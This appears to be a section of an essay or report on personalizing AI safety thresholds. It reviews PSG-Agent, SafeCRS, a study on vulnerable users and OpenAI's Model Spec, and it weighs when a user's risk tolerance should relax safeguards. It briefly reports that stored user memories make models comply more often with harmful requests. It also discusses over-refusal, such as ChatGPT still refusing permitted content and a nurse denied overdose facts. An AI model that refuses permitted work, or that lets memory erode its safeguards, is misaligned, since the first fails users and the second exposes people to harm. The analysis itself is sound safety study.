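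| System | Correct decisions | Unsafe requests it refused | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail | 53.3% | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 92.3% |
| GPT-4o with the request only | 61.9% | 24.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o with the request and chat history | 61.7% | 24.6% | 87.4% |
| PSG-Agent, running on GPT-4o | 79.7% | 61.6% | 93.9% |

Giving GPT-4o the chat history alone did not change how many unsafe requests it refused. It refused far more when used in PSG-Agent, which has it build a user profile and apply it.

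Whether PSG-Agent makes users safer depends on what it replaces. Of 100 requests that would be unsafe for the people making them, Llama Guard stops 15 and PSG-Agent stops 62, so adding PSG-Agent to an ordinary filter would be a large gain. But if a company had been refusing all such requests and then let PSG-Agent decide which users could have them answered, its users would be less safe, because PSG-Agent would let through 38 requests that the old rule would have stopped.

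Nearly half of the requests in the test were unsafe, a much larger share than a real assistant would see. The published figures imply that PSG-Agent refused about 4 percent of the safe requests. If only 1 in 100 requests were unsafe for the person making it, about six out of seven refusals would be mistakes.

The test of PSG-Agent used synthetic profiles rather than the measured tolerance of real people, and GPT-4o wrote the chats to reflect those profiles. Even so, PSG-Agent's profiling agent was right about personality and emotional state only 61 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for health. People mention an illness outright, but a reader usually has to infer their temperament. Risk tolerance is more like temperament, so PSG-Agent is better suited to protecting someone with a health condition than to relaxing a safeguard for someone who seems bold.

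### Film recommendations that respect sensitivities

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to recommend films and games without crossing a user's personal limits. It started from real requests for recommendations on Reddit and defined 20 sensitivities for films, such as a dislike of gore, a fear of needles or a history of self-harm. To find out what each film contains, it used IMDb's parents' guide and DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers record details such as whether an animal dies.

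The parents' guide gives each film a severity from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) in five categories. The risk of a film for a given sensitivity is

risk = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*₅*s*₅) / (3 × (*w*₁ + … + *w*₅))

where *s* is the severity in each category and *w* is how much that category matters. For a dislike of gore, violence has a weight of 1, frightening scenes have a weight of 0.3, and the other weights are zero. A film with moderate violence and moderately frightening scenes scores (2 + 0.6)/3.9, or 0.67. With only mildly frightening scenes, it scores 0.59. The cutoff is 0.66, so the system rejects the first film and allows the second. A specific warning on DoesTheDogDie, such as one about a mutilated finger, raises the risk to 1 whatever the other scores are.

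The weights depend on the type of sensitivity, but the cutoff is the same for everyone. If Pat finds gore unpleasant and her sister faints at the sight of blood, the system treats them alike. It has a profile of what bothers each user but no personal threshold for how much it bothers them.

Among the top five films that GPT-5.2 suggested, 35.1 percent broke the user's limit, compared with 1.2 percent for a SafeCRS model built on the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. SafeCRS's suggestions were modestly less relevant. Its top ten included 11.1 percent of the films that Reddit users had recommended in reply, compared with 13.8 percent for GPT-5.2. For games, the violation rate was 4.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 1.9 percent for SafeCRS.

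The difference for films probably overstates the benefit to users, because Hao and colleagues trained SafeCRS with the same scoring rule they used to test it. GPT-5.2 had no access to that rule, under which one minor warning could count as a full violation. People who checked 150 sets of suggestions from two other SafeCRS models also found very few violations, about 0.4 percent. But they did not check GPT-5.2's suggestions, so we don't know how many of its violations a viewer would have minded.

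The requests came from real people, but a language model assigned most of the sensitivities. It picked the one that seemed to fit each conversation, and a program then inserted a stock sentence, such as a request to avoid blood and gore. In one published example, someone asks for a powerful film like *Manchester by the Sea* and mentions no sensitivity, but the model assigned them a sensitivity to how films portray mental illness. Raters who checked 50 cases thought the assigned sensitivity fit the user 93.3 percent of the time, but nobody asked the users. The rarest phobias hardly appear in the data. For example, the model assigned a fear of needles in only about two of 21,425 conversations.

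SafeCRS is therefore good evidence that a recommender can stay within a known limit. Learning Pat's limit is a separate problem, and for films the easiest solution may be to let her tick the warnings that matter to her.

### Advice that is safe for some people only

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, studied the first kind of personalized safety, protecting vulnerable users. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money. Another model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once after reading a particular user's profile.

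People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented the profiles, which described clients of low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have a low income, heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. For these clients, the judge's scores for the same answers fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") once it had read the profile. For clients of low vulnerability, the scores stayed the same or rose. For clients of medium vulnerability, they fell by about a point for health answers but changed little for financial ones.

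In practice, users may tell the assistant some of these facts. Kempermann and colleagues therefore added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts using either professionals' ranking of what matters most for safe advice or regular chatbot users' ranking of what they would be likely to mention. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, which still left a gap of about one point between the ratings with and without the profile.

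Users seemed to choose relevant facts to share. Of the five facts they were most likely to mention, an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for money were also among the professionals' top five. But each profile had 14 facts, and the ones users left out may have mattered in combination. An assistant that asks two or three follow-up questions before giving advice about debt might learn more than one that relies on what the user volunteers. The experiment didn't test this because it used single questions.

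The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers did not check the judge's ratings against human experts' ratings. A model given details of illness, debt and isolation may give almost any advice a lower rating. The clients were also hypothetical, and the chatbot users only said what they would share, which may differ from what they type when they are worried.

All of this measured vulnerability, which is closer to low risk capacity than to risk tolerance. An assistant that adapted only to a user's willingness to gamble might loosen its safeguards for someone with heavy debts, who could least afford a loss.

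Stored memories could supply some of the missing facts without more questions. But Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that even harmless, truthful memories about a user can make language models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Developers who add memory to an assistant should therefore retest its fixed safeguards with the memory switched on.

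### What ChatGPT lets people change

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the fixed and adjustable rules in the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override the hard rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. For example, ChatGPT should refuse to help make a bomb, regardless of its settings or the user's explanation. Defaults apply until a developer or user asks for something else. ChatGPT has a default against abuse, but it should generally insult a user who asks to be roasted.

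An AI assistant can pick up a user's preferred tone or style from the conversation, but it should drop its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to. The same rule would suit personal thresholds for risk and offense. The assistant could infer that a user likes short answers, but wait for clear instructions before it stops warning them about anything.

The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully match it. The difference can be wide, as with sexual content. In February 2025, the company relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content, calling this a move away from "AI paternalism" (Fortune, 2025). In *Delayed Climax*, Wilkins quotes the new text as prohibiting only sexual content that involves minors. But some users found that ChatGPT still refused or watered down their requests.

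OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the mode still had no launch date and that the existing restrictions on erotica remained.

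The Decoder noted that one problem was that OpenAI's age-detection system mistook too many minors for adults. OpenAI had presented age prediction as a way both to protect teenagers and to "treat adults like adults", but the same error affects these aims differently. If the system mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult when assigning users to the teen version, he keeps the version of ChatGPT he already had. If an adult mode had relied on the same system, the mistake would have given him access to erotica he could not get before.

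ChatGPT's limits now differ between people mainly through its teen version. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, reports that this version restricts content and stops the chatbot from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that teenagers will also lose access to practical details about weapons, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Teenagers cannot get these limits lifted by showing that they are unusually mature. OpenAI's principles for users under 18 put teenagers' safety first, even when it conflicts with other goals.

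Adults have less choice when they want stricter limits. When they verify their age, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, though OpenAI offers adults some separate safety settings. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, objects that the company knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and withholds the improvements from adults. This is a weak argument for imposing the teen version on everyone, since many adults would find it patronizing, but a better one for offering it as an option. An adult who chooses stricter limits has told the company what she wants, so it doesn't need to estimate her tolerance, and respecting her choice does little harm.

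### When should a user's tolerance count?

One argument for letting Matt relax a safeguard is that it's his life. He may climb mountains or put his savings into one company, and few people think a stranger should stop him. An assistant that overrules him about his own files treats him as less competent than he is. Applying the same caution to everyone also harms people in less visible ways, such as when a nurse can't get a straight answer about overdoses.

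This argument applies only to risks that Matt takes for himself. A self-driving car with a bold passenger shouldn't follow other cars more closely, because the people in those cars haven't agreed to the extra risk. For the same reason, Matt's risk tolerance, however well we measure it, shouldn't affect whether a chatbot helps him build a weapon.

The user also has to understand what he is accepting, and he may not know how often an agent makes mistakes or which files it can reach. A developer could describe the worst plausible result in concrete terms, such as losing this year's photos, before offering to turn the check off.

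Developers still have duties when users give informed consent. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that reckless agents could create "responsibility gaps", in which nobody can be held accountable for the harm those agents do. They also point out that the rules for human agents vary widely. Lawyers must follow professional standards whatever their clients want, while personal assistants mostly agree terms with their employers. These differences reflect the stakes, how voluntary the relationship is and how it affects outsiders. By that reasoning, an AI that books restaurants could take most of its limits from the user, while one that manages savings should have some limits the user can't remove, much as an investment firm remains responsible for whether investments suit its clients.

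Duties of care can also make developers too cautious. The public may blame a company for a death its chatbot contributed to, but will rarely hear about people who were harmed because the chatbot refused to answer. A company that counted both kinds of harm might loosen some of its fixed limits.

Thresholds based on group averages can also protect people unequally. Suppose an assistant warns young men less often because they are bolder on average. A cautious young man then gets fewer warnings than an equally cautious older woman, and he never learns why. It would be fairer to relax a safeguard only on the basis of the person's own answer.

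ChatGPT's teen version also treats people by group, but it is easier to defend than a rule that gives men weaker safeguards than women. Unlike that rule, it adds protection, lets adults placed in it by mistake prove their age, and applies to each person only until they become an adult.

These arguments suggest different treatment for different safeguards:

| Safeguard | Who would bear the harm | Can anyone undo it? | Reasonable treatment |
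|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time between flights | The user | Mostly | Adapt it, starting from a guess if necessary |
| Extra health warnings | The user | Often not | Add them on a reasonable suspicion and let the user dismiss them |
| Hiding gore or insults | The user | Not the exposure | Let the user choose, and never loosen it from clicks alone |
| Asking before deleting files that have a backup | The user | Yes | Let the user turn it off after a clear explanation |
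| Asking before deleting the only copy | The user | No | Ask each time |
| Protecting other people's data | Others | No | Keep it fixed for the user |
| Refusing practical help with weapons of mass destruction | Others | No | Keep it fixed for everyone |

It can be hard to tell who would bear a loss. Matt's computer may hold his partner's photos, and an employee's files may belong to her employer. If the agent can't tell, it has a reason to keep the check.

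### Who sets the outer limits?

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed in 2023 that companies should allow personalization within bounds. Under their scheme, the law sets the outermost limits, each company adds its own, and users adapt the model to themselves within both sets of limits. OpenAI's system of hard rules and defaults is similar, though it also gives developers a say, ranking below the company and above the user.

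The main objection is that whoever sets the bounds will follow the norms of their own culture. A company may treat nudity as dangerous and gun advertisements as normal, or the reverse, and present the result as neutral safety. Kirk and colleagues take this concern seriously, and see personalization partly as a remedy for the power of a few developers to set norms for hundreds of millions of people.

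People disagree widely about blasphemy, alcohol and sex, so a fixed rule on these is bound to impose someone's taste. But very few cultures want strangers to have help with a biological weapon. A company can therefore answer much of the objection to fixed rules by having few of them and aiming them mainly at preventing harm to others.

Leaving the bounds to national law would still impose a culture on users. In a country that bans positive portrayals of gay couples, a film recommender that followed the law would have to hide such films from users who want to see them. Separate limits for each country would keep foreign companies from overriding the majority's standards, but would still let the majority override the minority's.

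Publishing the rules at least lets people see what they are arguing about. OpenAI gives this as one reason for making the Model Spec public, and it has changed the document in response to outside criticism. But publication doesn't give users a vote. Adults in Brazil still can't use ChatGPT for erotica, partly because an American company's staff, advisers and investors objected.
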